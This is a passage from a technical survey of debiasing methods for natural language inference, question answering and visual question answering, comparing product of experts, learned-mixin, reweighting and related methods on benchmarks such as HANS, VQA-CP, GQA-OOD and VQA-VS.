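A different form of reweighting, which used no bias-only model, did as well as the product on FEVER. Schuster and colleagues weighted each training claim so that short word sequences would no longer be associated with particular labels. In the comparison in *Mind the Trade-off*, both methods reached 61.7%, and this reweighting lost only 0.3 points in-distribution. Confidence regularization reached 60.5% and gained 0.6 points in-distribution. On the second version of the symmetric set, all the methods scored between 64.9% and 66.5%, compared with 64.4% for ordinary training.

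### Question answering, where reweighting fails

Reweighting has almost no effect on question answering. The next table gives Clark and colleagues' results, as F1 scores for SQuAD and exact-match accuracy for TriviaQA-CP. For AddSent, the bias-only model is the one that ignores numbers and pronouns. "Places" and "People" are the question types missing from the training data, and the column after each gives the in-distribution score.

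| Training method | AddSent | SQuAD | Places | In-distribution | People | In-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 42.5 | 80.6 | 41.2 | 59.3 | 39.7 | 55.3 |
| Reweighting | 41.6 | 80.6 | 40.1 | 59.2 | 40.0 | 55.4 |
| Product of experts | 47.2 | 78.6 | 44.4 | 60.0 | 40.6 | 55.2 |
| Learned-mixin | 42.3 | 80.4 | 41.2 | 61.6 | 41.3 | 56.1 |
| Learned-mixin with entropy penalty | 51.8 | 75.9 | 47.8 | 57.7 | 44.4 | 54.8 |

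Reweighting probably fails on SQuAD because there are so many possible answers. The label is a position in the passage, and the bias-only model spreads its probability over whole sentences. Suppose it gives the correct sentence a probability of 0.8 and the sentence has 25 words. The correct word then gets 0.032, and the example's weight is 1 − 0.032, or about 0.97. If the bias-only model gives the correct sentence only 0.1, the weight is 0.996. Because the weights are so similar, reweighting barely changes training. The product of experts depends on the ratios between probabilities, which remain large however many positions there are.

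Reweighting has the same weakness on the Excluder dataset from the previous section, which has only three labels. The added token names a wrong label 97% of the time, so the bias-only model gives that label 0.03 and the other two 0.485 each. Suppose the main model still gives every label one third. In 100 examples, the 97 that fit the pattern have a weight of 0.515 each under reweighting, and together they push the named label's score down by about 17. The three exceptions have a weight of 0.97 each and together push it up by about 2, so the main model still learns to rule out whatever label the token names. With product of experts, the 97 examples push the score down by 2.9 and the three exceptions push it up by the same amount, so the two effects cancel.

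Reweighting can remove a bias only by making the examples that contradict it count as much as all the others, and its weights never exceed one. Clark and colleagues conclude that reweighting needs at least a few bias-free examples to learn from. The method is better suited to HANS, because a fair number of MNLI pairs contradict the overlap model's prediction.

The penalized learned-mixin scores highest on every targeted test in the table, but its penalty was tuned on those tests, and it lowers the score on ordinary SQuAD by almost five points. The drops are smaller on TriviaQA-CP. The product of experts improved slightly in-distribution when the training data lacked questions about places.

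The strongest evidence for a learned weight comes from training data with biased answer positions. *Look at the First Sentence* trained BERT only on SQuAD questions whose answers lie in the first sentence of the passage and tested it on the full development set. All scores are F1.

| Training method | Answer in first sentence | Answer elsewhere | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.8 | 12.1 | 37.5 |
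| Product of experts | 87.1 | 18.7 | 42.2 |
| Learned-mixin | 85.2 | 79.8 | 81.6 |

The bias-only model is a fixed rule that gives words in the first sentence a log-score of 1 and all others 0. This makes a first-sentence word only *e* (about 2.7) times as likely as another word to be the answer. The rule is badly underconfident, because the answer is always in the first sentence in this training set, and the product of experts leaves most of the bias in the main model. The learned-mixin's weight on the rule averaged 7.42, which raises the ratio to about 1,700. Much of its advantage here may therefore come from correcting the rule's overall confidence rather than from treating examples differently. A product of experts with a sharper rule would be a useful comparison.

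Shuffling the sentences of each training passage did equally well, bringing ordinary BERT to 81.9, against 85.1 for training on the same number of randomly chosen questions. The researchers do not regard shuffling as a general solution, since it destroys the links between sentences and leaves finer position cues in place. With the full SQuAD training set, where answers occur throughout the passage, the training method made little difference. Ordinary training scored 88.6, the product 88.9 and the learned-mixin 88.4.

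### When most examples follow the bias

Confidence regularization also struggles when exceptions are rare. Quora Question Pairs (QQP) is a dataset of question pairs in which the task is to say whether the two questions are duplicates. Shared words are a strong cue. PAWS is a test set of pairs that share most of their words, and the majority of them are not duplicates. *Mind the Trade-off* gives separate accuracies for the two labels, in percent:

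| Training method | QQP duplicates | QQP non-duplicates | PAWS duplicates | PAWS non-duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.4 | 92.5 | 96.9 | 9.8 |
| Learned-mixin | 77.5 | 91.9 | 69.7 | 51.7 |
| Product of experts | 80.8 | 93.5 | 71.0 | 49.9 |
| Confidence regularization | 85.0 | 91.5 | 91.0 | 19.8 |

An overlap model alone gets almost 80% of the QQP training pairs right. It gives the correct label a probability above 0.8 on 53% of the QQP training pairs, compared with only 12% on MNLI. Confidence regularization therefore turns most QQP labels into nearly even splits, which leaves the main model little to learn from.

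Product of experts and learned-mixin improved much more than reweighting on non-duplicates, but they lost over 25 points on PAWS duplicates. Part of the change is a general shift toward answering "not a duplicate". A single accuracy figure for PAWS would hide this shift, because most PAWS pairs are non-duplicates.

Adding real exceptions to the training data helped. With 2,500 PAWS pairs included, confidence regularization reached 77.1% on the rest, compared with 71.6% for ordinary training. Product of experts reached 93% on the non-duplicates, but its performance on duplicates again dropped sharply.

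### Differences between runs

Training runs that differ only in random seed can have nearly the same in-distribution accuracy but very different accuracy on the targeted test. For ordinary BERT, *Mind the Trade-off* reports a standard deviation of 0.3 points on the MNLI development set and 1.1 on HANS. With product of experts, the standard deviation on HANS was 2.6. HANS accuracy likely varies more because MNLI contains few pairs that contradict the overlap rule, so the training data barely constrain how a model handles them.

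Single runs can give very different results. In a recent replication, *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) trained BERT with a product of experts using three seeds. The three models scored 50.9%, 74.7% and 37.4% on the non-entailed HANS pairs that test plain word overlap, although their MNLI accuracy varied by only a few tenths of a point.

Clark and colleagues also noticed large differences between runs on HANS and suspected that combining two models makes training less stable. With product of experts, the spread between runs on HANS more than doubled in both *Mind the Trade-off* and *UNMASK*, but it fell from 1.9 to 0.6 in the four runs of Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues.

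With a standard deviation of 2.5 points and five runs per method, two averages have to differ by about three points before chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Most of the reported gains of the product of experts over ordinary training on HANS are larger than that, but many of the differences between debiasing methods are not, including the 1.3-point lead of reweighting over the product in Clark and colleagues' results. The three-point lead of the focal loss over the product is more convincing, because both methods varied little between runs in that study.

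### The in-distribution cost

In these studies, product of experts usually loses 0 to 2.5 points of in-distribution accuracy with BERT on NLI and FEVER. Weaker main models tend to lose more. There are two explanations for the loss, and they have different consequences.

Two things may explain why debiased models do worse on data like the training set. The bias may help on such data, in which case no change of method would avoid the resulting loss. The main model may also get too little training on the examples that the bias-only model gets right, and a better method could recover that part of the loss.

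*Mind the Trade-off* traces most of the product's loss on MNLI to the examples that the overlap model predicts well. Adding the overlap model back at test time restored ordinary BERT's accuracy, but also its poor score on HANS. Both explanations predict this result, so it is not evidence for one over the other.

Confidence regularization matched product of experts' score on HANS without losing accuracy on MNLI, so at least some of the accuracy that product of experts lost on MNLI was avoidable. It also made the main model's confidence more accurate. On the matched development set, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 9.0 points to 5.4 with confidence regularization and to 7.7 with product of experts.

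However, the comparison is not entirely fair to the product, because confidence regularization also has a teacher. Learning from a teacher's probabilities can improve a model with no debiasing at all. The same paper tested this by leaving out the softening step:

| Training method | HANS | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 61.1 | 84.3 |
| Teacher's probabilities, not softened | 64.4 | 84.6 |
| Original labels, weighted by the softened probability of the correct label | 65.3 | 84.7 |
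| Full confidence regularization | 69.1 | 84.3 |

The teacher alone accounts for 3.3 of the eight points gained on HANS, although it uses no information about the bias. A product of experts trained with a teacher might also lose less on MNLI, but *Mind the Trade-off* does not include one.

Amirkhani and Pilehvar found that BERT and a bias-only model often rely on different words, and they argue for keeping more of the biased examples. On about one in six examples in the MNLI development set, BERT and the hypothesis-only model were both right but relied on clearly different words.

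The paper proposes making the discount depend on the label as well. In FEVER, BERT and the claim-only model most often relied on different words when the evidence supported the claim, so those examples could keep more of their weight. The paper only compares existing models and does not test this proposal by training one with the new weights.

Even the more flexible learned-mixin involves some trade-off. Shinoda and colleagues trained BERT on SQuAD questions whose answers come after the nearest word shared with the question. Using learned-mixin with a learned bias-only model raised the F1 score from 69.5 to 75.9 on answers three or more words before the shared word, a position missing from training, but lowered it from 88.4 to 86.3 on answers directly after the shared word.

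### Replications from 2025 and 2026

*UNMASK* is the most useful recent test of product of experts, although it still uses BERT and RoBERTa. To find biased features, Ravuru and Srivastava had GPT-4o look at 5,000 MNLI examples without labels and propose surface patterns as short computer expressions, such as a test for negation in the hypothesis. They kept patterns that were associated with a label in two separate parts of the data. The ten they selected include negation, hypothesis length and three forms of word overlap.

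To check whether a trained model used a pattern, they had GPT-4o rewrite examples to remove the pattern but keep the correct label, and measured the change in the model's prediction. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. They then used a shallow classifier over the patterns as the bias-only model. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three seeds. The last three columns cover only the non-entailment pairs in HANS, split by the type of overlap they test.

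| Main model and training method | HANS | Plain word overlap | Unbroken stretch | Grammatical unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 52.4 ± 1.7 | 9.5 | 1.4 | 5.3 |
| BERT, product of experts | 63.8 ± 4.1 | 54.3 | 15.3 | 29.0 |
| RoBERTa, ordinary | 74.5 ± 1.4 | 80.5 | 30.2 | 40.7 |
| RoBERTa, product of experts | 78.0 ± 1.1 | 88.4 | 36.4 | 52.0 |

BERT gained more from debiasing here than in the earlier studies, partly because ordinary training did worse here. Debiasing lowered its MNLI score by 0.9 points. The debiased BERT still misclassified most non-entailments of the two narrower HANS types, and it scored well below an ordinary RoBERTa. Better pretraining therefore improved HANS scores more than debiasing did, and it left less for the product of experts to correct.

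The rewritten examples measure reliance on the patterns more directly, and the methods rank differently on them. Product of experts reduced the average effect of removing a pattern from BERT's input by 52%, with a standard deviation of 23 points across seeds. Fine-tuning the whole model on data balanced by label and pattern reduced it by 62%, with a standard deviation of 6 points, but the fine-tuned model reached only 56.8% on HANS. A model can apparently become less sensitive to the listed patterns without improving much on HANS.

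The ranking changed again on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labeled as toxic or harmless, many of which mention a demographic group. Ravuru and Srivastava report accuracy on the combination of label and group where the model does worst. Product of experts raised this from 59.0% to 66.0% for BERT, but retraining only the last layer on balanced data raised it to 71.8%. On MNLI, retraining the last layer lowered BERT's accuracy by 3.4 points without making it more robust. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that the cues on CivilComments are concentrated in the toxic class, where a new last layer can correct for them, while the cues in MNLI are spread over three labels.

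In *Enhancing the QA Model through a Multi-domain Debiasing Framework*, Wang and Lee (2026) applied confidence regularization to ELECTRA-small, a small pretrained language model, on SQuAD. F1 rose from 59.4 to 60.4 on AddSent and from 85.9 to 86.5 on ordinary SQuAD, which agrees with the earlier finding that the method does little harm to in-distribution performance. But gains this small could come from the teacher alone, and the study did not test a version without the softening step.

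*DBR* (2025) compares many methods, but its learned-mixin scores on MNLI and HANS match those that Clark and colleagues published in 2019, so at least those scores are not a new replication. Mathew's "product of experts" is a form of reweighting. He reports that it lowered SNLI accuracy only from 89.3% to 89.1%, while agreement with a hypothesis-only model fell from 49.9% to 45.0%. This is weak evidence even for reweighting, because the paper gives the hypothesis-only model's accuracy as 57.7% in one place and 45.8% in another.

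## Visual question answering: methods and disputed benchmarks

On datasets older than VQA-CP, a model could often guess the answer to a question without using the picture. *Counterfactual VQA* (Niu, Tang and colleagues, 2020) reports that on the first large VQA dataset, always answering "tennis" to questions about sport gives about 40% accuracy, and always answering "yes" to "Do you see a..." gives about 90%. VQA v2 pairs each question with two similar images that have different answers, which weakened such patterns but did not remove them. VQA-CP makes them misleading at test time. Debiasing methods have made some of their largest reported gains on VQA-CP, but researchers dispute what those gains mean.

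### Scoring each answer separately

The bias-only model of Clark and colleagues takes only the question's type, such as "what color is", as input. Their main model is BottomUpTopDown (UpDn), a standard VQA model from 2018 that runs an object detector on the image and attends to the detected regions.

People often give different acceptable answers to the same question about a photo. UpDn therefore does not make the candidate answers compete in one softmax. It treats each as a separate two-class problem, right or wrong, and uses the sigmoid function, σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*)), to turn each score into a probability. These probabilities need not add up to one. The product of experts then combines the two models once per answer. If the main model gives an answer a probability of *m* and the bias-only model gives it *h*, the combined probability is

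*c* = *m* · *h* / (*m* · *h* + (1 − *m*) · (1 − *h*))

which is the same as multiplying the two models' odds. If the bias-only model gives "tennis" 0.7 and the main model gives it 0.4, the combined probability is 0.61. The loss is the sum of the cross-entropies over all the candidate answers. Some answers never occur with a given question type in training, so the bias-only model gives them a probability of zero, and no evidence from the main model could then raise the product. Clark and colleagues avoid this by adding a small learned amount to the bias-only probabilities.

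With ordinary training, UpDn scored 39.2% on VQA-CP v2. The product of experts reached only 39.9% and reweighting 40.1%. The learned-mixin reached 48.7%, or 52.1% with the entropy penalty. Two earlier methods, which train the model adversarially against a question-only classifier, had reached 41.2% and 42.3%.

### Why the learned weight matters so much here

Question types are a crude guide to answers. "Is this a photo or painting?" belongs to the type "is this a", whose usual answer is "no", but "no" makes no sense here. The rest of the question shows whether the usual answer is plausible, which breaks the independence assumption behind the plain product of experts. The learned-mixin can adjust for this by changing the bias-only model's weight for each question. It used a weight of 0.00 on the photo question and 4.65 on "Is this a black bear?", where the answer was "no".

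The size of the second weight suggests another, less flattering reason. Suppose that "no" is right for 70% of the training questions of some type, and that for one of these questions, the full question and image make "no" 95% likely, which is odds of 19 to 1. The plain product divides these odds by the bias odds of 2.3 to 1, so the ideal main model still gives "no" a probability of 0.89. With a weight of 4.65, the bias odds grow to about 51 to 1, and the ideal main model gives "no" a probability of only 0.27, so it answers "yes" despite good evidence for "no". This helps on VQA-CP because answers that are common in training tend to be rare in the test set.

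The scores by answer type fit this account. Xinzhe Han and colleagues report in *Greedy Gradient Ensemble for Robust Visual Question Answering* that the learned-mixin without a penalty raised accuracy on yes/no questions from 43.0% to 70.4%, but only from 45.8% to 46.4% on questions whose answer is neither yes, no nor a number. The ordinary model's 43.0% is worse than random guessing, so a model could gain a lot on yes/no questions just by no longer preferring the usual answer.

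Han and colleagues also tested the penalized learned-mixin on a main model whose answer classifier received only image features. Accuracy on VQA-CP rose from 33.2% to 43.7%, even though the classifier had no question from which to learn a shortcut. They conclude that the method improves scores mainly by penalizing the most common training answers. In another test, they applied such a penalty explicitly by training the model a second time at each step, with its own most confident answers removed from the correct labels. Adding this to the penalized learned-mixin raised accuracy on VQA-CP to 58.1%, but the combination scored only 43.3% on VQA v2, where ordinary training scores 63.8%.

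### RUBi: masking the scores

Several other VQA methods train the main model alongside a question-only model. In *RUBi*, Cadene, Dancette and colleagues (2019) attach a question-only branch that produces a mask with one number between 0 and 1 for each answer. During training, they multiply the main model's scores by the mask and then apply softmax.

Their example is "What color is the banana?", for which the mask is high for "yellow" and low for other colors. If the banana is yellow, the mask raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.80 to 0.94, and the loss falls from 0.22 to 0.06. If the banana is green, the mask lowers the probability of the correct answer from 0.50 to 0.30, and the loss rises from 0.69 to 1.20. The main model therefore learns less from yellow bananas and more from green ones, much as it would with a product of experts.

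However, a product of experts adds the two models' scores, whereas RUBi multiplies the main model's scores by the mask. A mask value near zero pulls a score toward zero, which lowers a positive score but raises a negative one. For a product, the ideal main model equals the full probabilities divided by the biased ones, but this result does not carry over to RUBi.

Cadene and colleagues train the main model and the network that makes the mask together, updating both with the loss on the masked scores. At the same time, a separate loss trains the question-only branch to predict the answer, but they block its gradient from the question encoder that the branch shares with the main model. They discard the branch after training. Over five runs, RUBi raised the accuracy of their own simple VQA model on VQA-CP v2 from 38.5% to 47.1%. Accuracy rose from 42.9% to 68.7% on yes/no questions and from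 12.8% to 20.3% on number questions, but stayed at 43.2% on other questions.

### Counterfactual VQA: subtracting at test time

Niu and colleagues object to discarding the question-only branch, because questions also contain legitimate information. For example, "what color" should narrow the answer to colors, but it should not determine that the answer is yellow. Their method, CF-VQA, keeps the branch and corrects for its influence at test time.

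It trains three branches together: one sees the question, one the image, and one both. Call their scores for an answer *z*_q, *z*_v and *z*_k. In the better-performing version, the combined score is log σ(*z*_q + *z*_v + *z*_k). At test time the method also computes what the score would be if the model had read the question but never seen the image. To do so it replaces *z*_v and *z*_k with a constant *c*, which is the same for every answer. It then picks the answer with the largest difference:

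log σ(*z*_q + *z*_v + *z*_k) − log σ(*z*_q + 2*c*)

In causal terms, this is the total effect of the question and image minus the direct effect of the question. Training adjusts *c* so that the two sets of probabilities are about equally sharp.

If the method simply added the scores, *z*_q would cancel, and the question-only branch would not affect the choice. The log-sigmoid prevents this, but it can also make the method pick the answer that the question makes less likely. For example, if *c* is 0, *z*_q is 1 for "no" and −1 for "yes", and the other two branches together add 1 to both, the difference is 0.19 for "no" and 0.62 for "yes", so the method picks "yes". If the other branches instead subtract 1 from both, it picks "no". How far the method reverses the bias therefore depends on the scores from the image.

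Niu and colleagues compared two ways of using a network trained with a question-only branch. With UpDn, discarding the branch gave 47.3% accuracy on VQA-CP v2, and subtracting its effect gave 53.6%. Most of the improvement was again on yes/no questions, where accuracy rose from 72.3% to 91.2%. On questions with other answers, it rose from 43.7% to 45.0%. In their framework, RUBi and the learned-mixin are special cases that measure a slightly different causal effect. Switching RUBi to their subtraction raised its accuracy from 47.1% to 54.7%. For the learned-mixin, the subtraction requires another constant. The best value improved accuracy by over eight points, but their method for learning *c* from the training data did not find it.

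CF-VQA was also tested on in-distribution questions from VQA-CP, with two architectures and two ways of combining the scores. The version with the highest out-of-distribution accuracy (55.1%) had the lowest in-distribution accuracy (57.9%), while the version with the lowest out-of-distribution accuracy (49.7%) had the highest in-distribution accuracy (65.5%).

### Greedy gradient ensemble: one bias after another

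Han and colleagues think VQA has two language biases that need separate treatment. Distribution bias is the uneven frequency of answers to each type of question. Shortcut bias is the link between the wording of particular questions and their answers. Their greedy gradient ensemble represents distribution bias with a table of answer frequencies by question type, and shortcut bias with a question-only network. They train the network to predict what the table leaves unexplained, and the main model to predict what the table and network together leave unexplained.

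The order of fitting seems to matter. On VQA-CP v2, using only the table gave 48.3%, using only the network gave about 44%, and fitting them in sequence gave 57.3%. Training on the sum of the outputs of both biased models and the main model gave 35.5%, which is worse than no debiasing.

The table shows their comparison of methods, all with UpDn as the main model. Figures are accuracies in percent. For the last column, each method was retrained from scratch on VQA v2.

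| Training method | VQA-CP v2 | Yes/no | Number | Other | VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.9 | 43.0 | 12.1 | 45.8 | 63.8 |
| RUBi | 45.4 | 63.0 | 11.9 | 44.3 | 58.2 |
| Learned-mixin | 48.8 | 70.4 | 14.2 | 46.4 | 63.3 |
| Learned-mixin with entropy penalty | 52.7 | 73.0 | 31.9 | 47.8 | 56.4 |
| CF-VQA | 53.7 | 91.3 | 12.8 | 45.2 | 63.7 |
| Greedy gradient ensemble | 57.3 | 87.0 | 27.8 | 49.6 | 59.1 |

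Overall accuracy rises by up to 17 points, but accuracy on "other" questions never rises by more than four. The evidence for a real improvement on these questions is strongest for greedy gradient ensemble. It also did best on a measure of whether the model used the right part of the image, calculated as how often this happens with right answers minus how often it happens with wrong ones. It scored 15.3 points, against 10.6 for the penalized learned-mixin and 3.9 for ordinary training.

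### How to score well without answering better

In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, Teney and colleagues identify three common practices that inflate these scores.

The most basic approach is to exploit how VQA-CP was built. For each question type, the answer frequencies in the test set are roughly the inverse of those in training, so a method that learns to avoid common training answers will do well. Some methods even use the same question types that define the split. These methods might not help at all if the bias came from another source, such as the objects in the image.

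VQA-CP has no official validation set, so many researchers, including Clark and colleagues, have also tuned their methods on the test set. Such tuning can make a method exploit the inverse frequencies even if nobody designed it to.

Finally, researchers usually measure in-distribution accuracy by training a new model on VQA v2. Yes and no are about equally common answers in that dataset, so a method that suppresses common answers has little to suppress and seems harmless. But the model that scored well on VQA-CP may be much less accurate on data like its own training set.

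To show how much these practices can achieve, Teney and colleagues built some deliberately simple methods:

- **Random answers** are drawn from the training frequencies for the question's type.
- **Inverted random answers** use the inverse of those frequencies, so rare training answers become likely.
- **Top answer masked** takes an ordinary UpDn model and always rejects its favorite answer.
- **Random images** adds copies of the training questions with the wrong pictures, and penalizes the model for giving the original answer a high probability. A number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

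The table gives accuracy in percent. "Held-out" is a set of 8,000 questions kept back from the VQA-CP training data. The last column again gives the accuracy of a copy retrained on VQA v2.

| Method | Held-out | VQA-CP v2 test | Yes/no | Number | Other | VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 37.6 | 10.4 | 25.9 | 9.3 | 2.6 | 32.0 |
| Inverted random answers | 24.4 | 31.8 | 83.3 | 49.3 | 0.0 | 27.5 |
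| Ordinary UpDn | 64.7 | 38.8 | 43.0 | 12.2 | 44.0 | 59.9 |
| Top answer masked | 30.9 | 40.6 | 82.4 | 27.6 | 22.3 | 31.8 |
| Random images, λ = 5 | 59.3 | 51.2 | 75.1 | 24.3 | 46.0 | 59.2 |
| Random images, λ = 12 | 54.2 | 55.4 | 83.9 | 41.6 | 44.2 | 57.2 |

Inverted random answers are generated without the image, using only the first few words of the question. They still beat every published method in the comparison on yes/no and number questions, including the penalized learned-mixin. Rejecting the model's top-ranked answer gives a higher overall test score than accepting it.

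The random-image method is much closer to the serious methods. With λ = 12, its overall accuracy is higher than the penalized learned-mixin's 52.0%. Its accuracy on the held-out questions is ten points lower than that of ordinary training, but the gap seems to be less than three points after retraining on VQA v2.

Some of its gain is real. When Teney and colleagues trained and tested only on the difficult questions, those with answers other than yes/no or numbers, a moderate λ raised test accuracy from 46.0% to 48.0% but lowered held-out accuracy by a similar amount, from 59.1% to 56.9%. This small improvement is hard to see in overall accuracy, where yes/no and number questions account for most of the changes.

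Teney and colleagues still consider VQA-CP useful if researchers change how they use it. They recommend testing the same trained model on held-out training data and analyzing only the "other" questions, where guessing seldom works. They also ask researchers to tune baselines as carefully as new methods, average small differences over several runs, and check that the effect of a penalty grows with its strength. For new datasets, they suggest including several kinds and degrees of shift, and pairs of examples in which a small change to the question or image changes the answer.

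The plain learned-mixin's nine-point gain on VQA-CP nearly disappears when only the "other" questions are counted, and the penalized version's gain shrinks to one or two points. This comparison may be a little unfair to both, since most published methods were tuned for overall accuracy and might do better on these questions if tuned for them.

### Gains from regularization

Other methods aim to make the model rely on the relevant part of the image. HINT trains it to rank image regions by importance as people do, and SCR penalizes it when unimportant regions influence the correct answer more than important ones. Both improve UpDn by eight or nine points on VQA-CP v2.

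Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested whether HINT and SCR improve accuracy by making models look at the right image regions. They trained HINT with human importance scores, with those scores reversed so that irrelevant regions counted most, and with random scores. Accuracy was 48.2%, 48.0% and 48.1% respectively, compared with 40.1% for ordinary training. SCR's accuracy was between 49.1% and 49.2% in all these conditions. The versions of each method were also right and wrong on mostly the same questions, with about 90% agreement or more.

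All the versions fit the training data less well. HINT with the human scores lowered accuracy on the VQA-CP training set from 84.0% to 73.9%. Shrestha and colleagues suspected that the poorer fit alone made the models rely less on the usual answers, so they tried a penalty that pushes every answer's score toward zero, right or wrong. A model trained with this penalty on a fixed 1% of the training examples reached 48.9% accuracy on the test set.

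They did not run this test on products of experts, but the result is relevant to that method too. The learned-mixin without a penalty scored 48.7%, so a method that uses no information about the bias can do just as well on this benchmark. A similar control would show how much of the learned-mixin's gain depends on having a bias-only model.

### GQA-OOD: rare answers in natural data

VQA-CP splits its data artificially, whereas later benchmarks use unusual examples from data with its natural biases. In *Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?*, Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues (2020) built GQA-OOD from GQA, a dataset of generated questions about real photos. They group questions by type and object, so that questions about the color of a rose form one group. Within each unbalanced group, they count an answer as rare if it occurs at most 1.2 times as often as the group's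 average answer. A model trains on the ordinary GQA training set, and a single test measures its accuracy on both common and rare answers.

They trained UpDn with several debiasing methods. For the product of experts and the learned-mixin, they used the answer frequencies in each group as the bias-only model. They left out the entropy penalty because results were better without it. The table shows accuracy in percent.

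| Training method | All | Rare answers | Common answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46.4 ± 1.1 | 42.1 ± 0.9 | 49.1 ± 1.1 |
| RUBi | 38.8 ± 2.4 | 35.7 ± 2.3 | 40.8 ± 2.7 |
| RUBi, keeping the question-only branch | 46.7 ± 1.3 | 42.1 ± 1.0 | 49.4 ± 1.5 |
| Learned-mixin | 34.5 ± 0.7 | 32.2 ± 1.2 | 35.9 ± 1.2 |
| Product of experts | 33.1 ± 0.4 | 30.8 ± 1.0 | 34.5 ± 0.5 |

All three debiasing methods did worse than ordinary training on rare answers, where they should have helped. The gap between common and rare answers narrowed only because accuracy fell more on common answers. Adding RUBi's question-only branch back at test time restored the lost accuracy on both. The branch had evidently learned information in place of the main model, which needed it for rare answers as well.

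The choice of bias-only model may explain part of the drop in accuracy. GQA's groups are far narrower than the 65 question types of VQA-CP, and the usual color of a rose is closer to real knowledge than the usual answer to "what color". Product of experts might have lost less accuracy with a bias-only model based on broader groups.

Kervadec and colleagues also trained a model that receives a correct list of the objects in the picture instead of image features. Its accuracy hardly depended on how rare the answer was. This suggests that ordinary models fall back on common answers partly because they fail to recognize what the image shows, and no change to the loss can fix that directly. In *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) defend methods like HINT with a related argument. They argue that commonly used image features often lack the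 information needed to answer the question, and that grounding methods are much more effective when training and testing take this into account.

### VQA-CE and VQA-VS: shortcuts that involve the image

A model can also take shortcuts that use the image. Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, searched the VQA v2 training set for simple rules that predict an answer from a few words in the question and objects in the image. One rule answers "tennis" when the question contains "what" and "sport" and the image contains a racket. It is right for 98% of the 667 training examples it matches, but it fails on a validation question about the sports field in the background, where the correct answer is "soccer".

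The search found 1.12 million rules that each matched at least about eight training examples and were right at least 30% of the time. About 90% of them combine question words with image objects. A question-only model cannot represent these combined rules, so a product of experts built on one does not train the main model to avoid them.

Dancette and colleagues' benchmark, VQA-CE, consists of validation questions on which the rules give the wrong answer. It can test any model trained on VQA v2 without retraining. They found that most debiasing methods did not significantly improve accuracy on these questions, and often lowered it on the full validation set. The survey *Robust Visual Question Answering* (2023) lists overall accuracy of 61.9% for RUBi and 63.5% for ordinary UpDn.

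Si, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut*, went on to separate the kinds of shortcut. Their benchmark, VQA-VS, has nine test sets, each for a different cue or combination of cues:

- four use only the question: its type, a keyword, a pair of keywords, or the type with a keyword
- two use only the image: an object or a pair of objects
- three combine an object with the question type, a keyword, or both

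For each question, they pick the keyword and object most strongly associated with its answer, then select rare answers in much the same way as Kervadec and colleagues. All nine sets share one training set, which keeps its natural answer frequencies. The benchmark also includes an in-distribution test set, and researchers are meant to choose their settings on in-distribution validation data.

The penalized learned-mixin scored higher than UpDn with ordinary training on only a few of the nine sets, and its average across them was slightly lower (45.9% versus 46.8%). This suggests that much of its 12-point gain on VQA-CP depended on the shift between training and test answers that VQA-CP creates.

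Better pretraining helped more on both benchmarks built from rare answers. LXMERT, a model pretrained on about nine million pairs of questions and images, scored 53.7% on VQA-VS. On GQA-OOD, LXMERT scored 49.8% on rare answers, compared with 42.1% for UpDn, but LXMERT's accuracy was eight points higher on common answers. LXMERT is small and old by current standards, so these scores don't establish how often today's vision-language models answer from the question alone. Withholding the image, as Agrawal and colleagues did with earlier models, would measure this more directly.

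## Do the gains extend beyond the targeted bias?

Tests such as HANS measure whether a model has stopped using one pattern. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that such tests don't show whether the model now uses features relevant to the task, and that removing a known shortcut can push a model toward an unknown one. A higher score may therefore mean that the main model has learned more of the task, or that it has moved to a hidden bias, another unreliable pattern in the data that nobody targeted. On VQA, most of the gains shrank or vanished outside VQA-CP. For text and image classification, researchers have tested debiased models on unrelated datasets, and have also planted a second bias in the training data to see how debiasing affects it.

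### Transfer to other NLI datasets

The most favorable evidence comes from Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, who trained BERT on SNLI with a hypothesis-only model as the bias-only model, then tested it on 12 other datasets. Some are ordinary NLI datasets, such as SciTail, which comes from science questions. Others are different tasks rewritten as sentence pairs, such as DPR (working out what a pronoun refers to) and SPR (the roles that people and things play in an event). The table gives accuracy in percent.

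| Test dataset | Ordinary | Product of experts | Change | Change with debiased focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciTail | 67.6 | 71.4 | +3.8 | +1.7 |
| SPR | 59.9 | 62.5 | +2.6 | +1.6 |
| QQP | 67.8 | 68.6 | +0.8 | +1.5 |
| JOCI | 50.1 | 50.9 | +0.8 | +1.1 |
| DPR | 49.5 | 50.1 | +0.6 | +1.2 |
| GLUE diagnostic | 54.1 | 54.7 | +0.6 | +0.7 |
| MPE | 69.5 | 70.1 | +0.6 | +0.7 |
| ADD1 | 87.3 | 87.9 | +0.5 | +1.5 |
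| FN+ | 53.2 | 53.5 | +0.4 | +1.6 |
| SICK | 57.1 | 57.3 | +0.2 | +0.9 |
| MNLI mismatched | 74.0 | 73.5 | −0.5 | 0.0 |
| MNLI matched | 74.4 | 73.6 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

The two losses are expected, because MNLI's biases are very similar to SNLI's and a model that doesn't use them loses a useful signal on MNLI. The other ten datasets all show gains, but eight of those gains are below one point, and on DPR both models score near chance.

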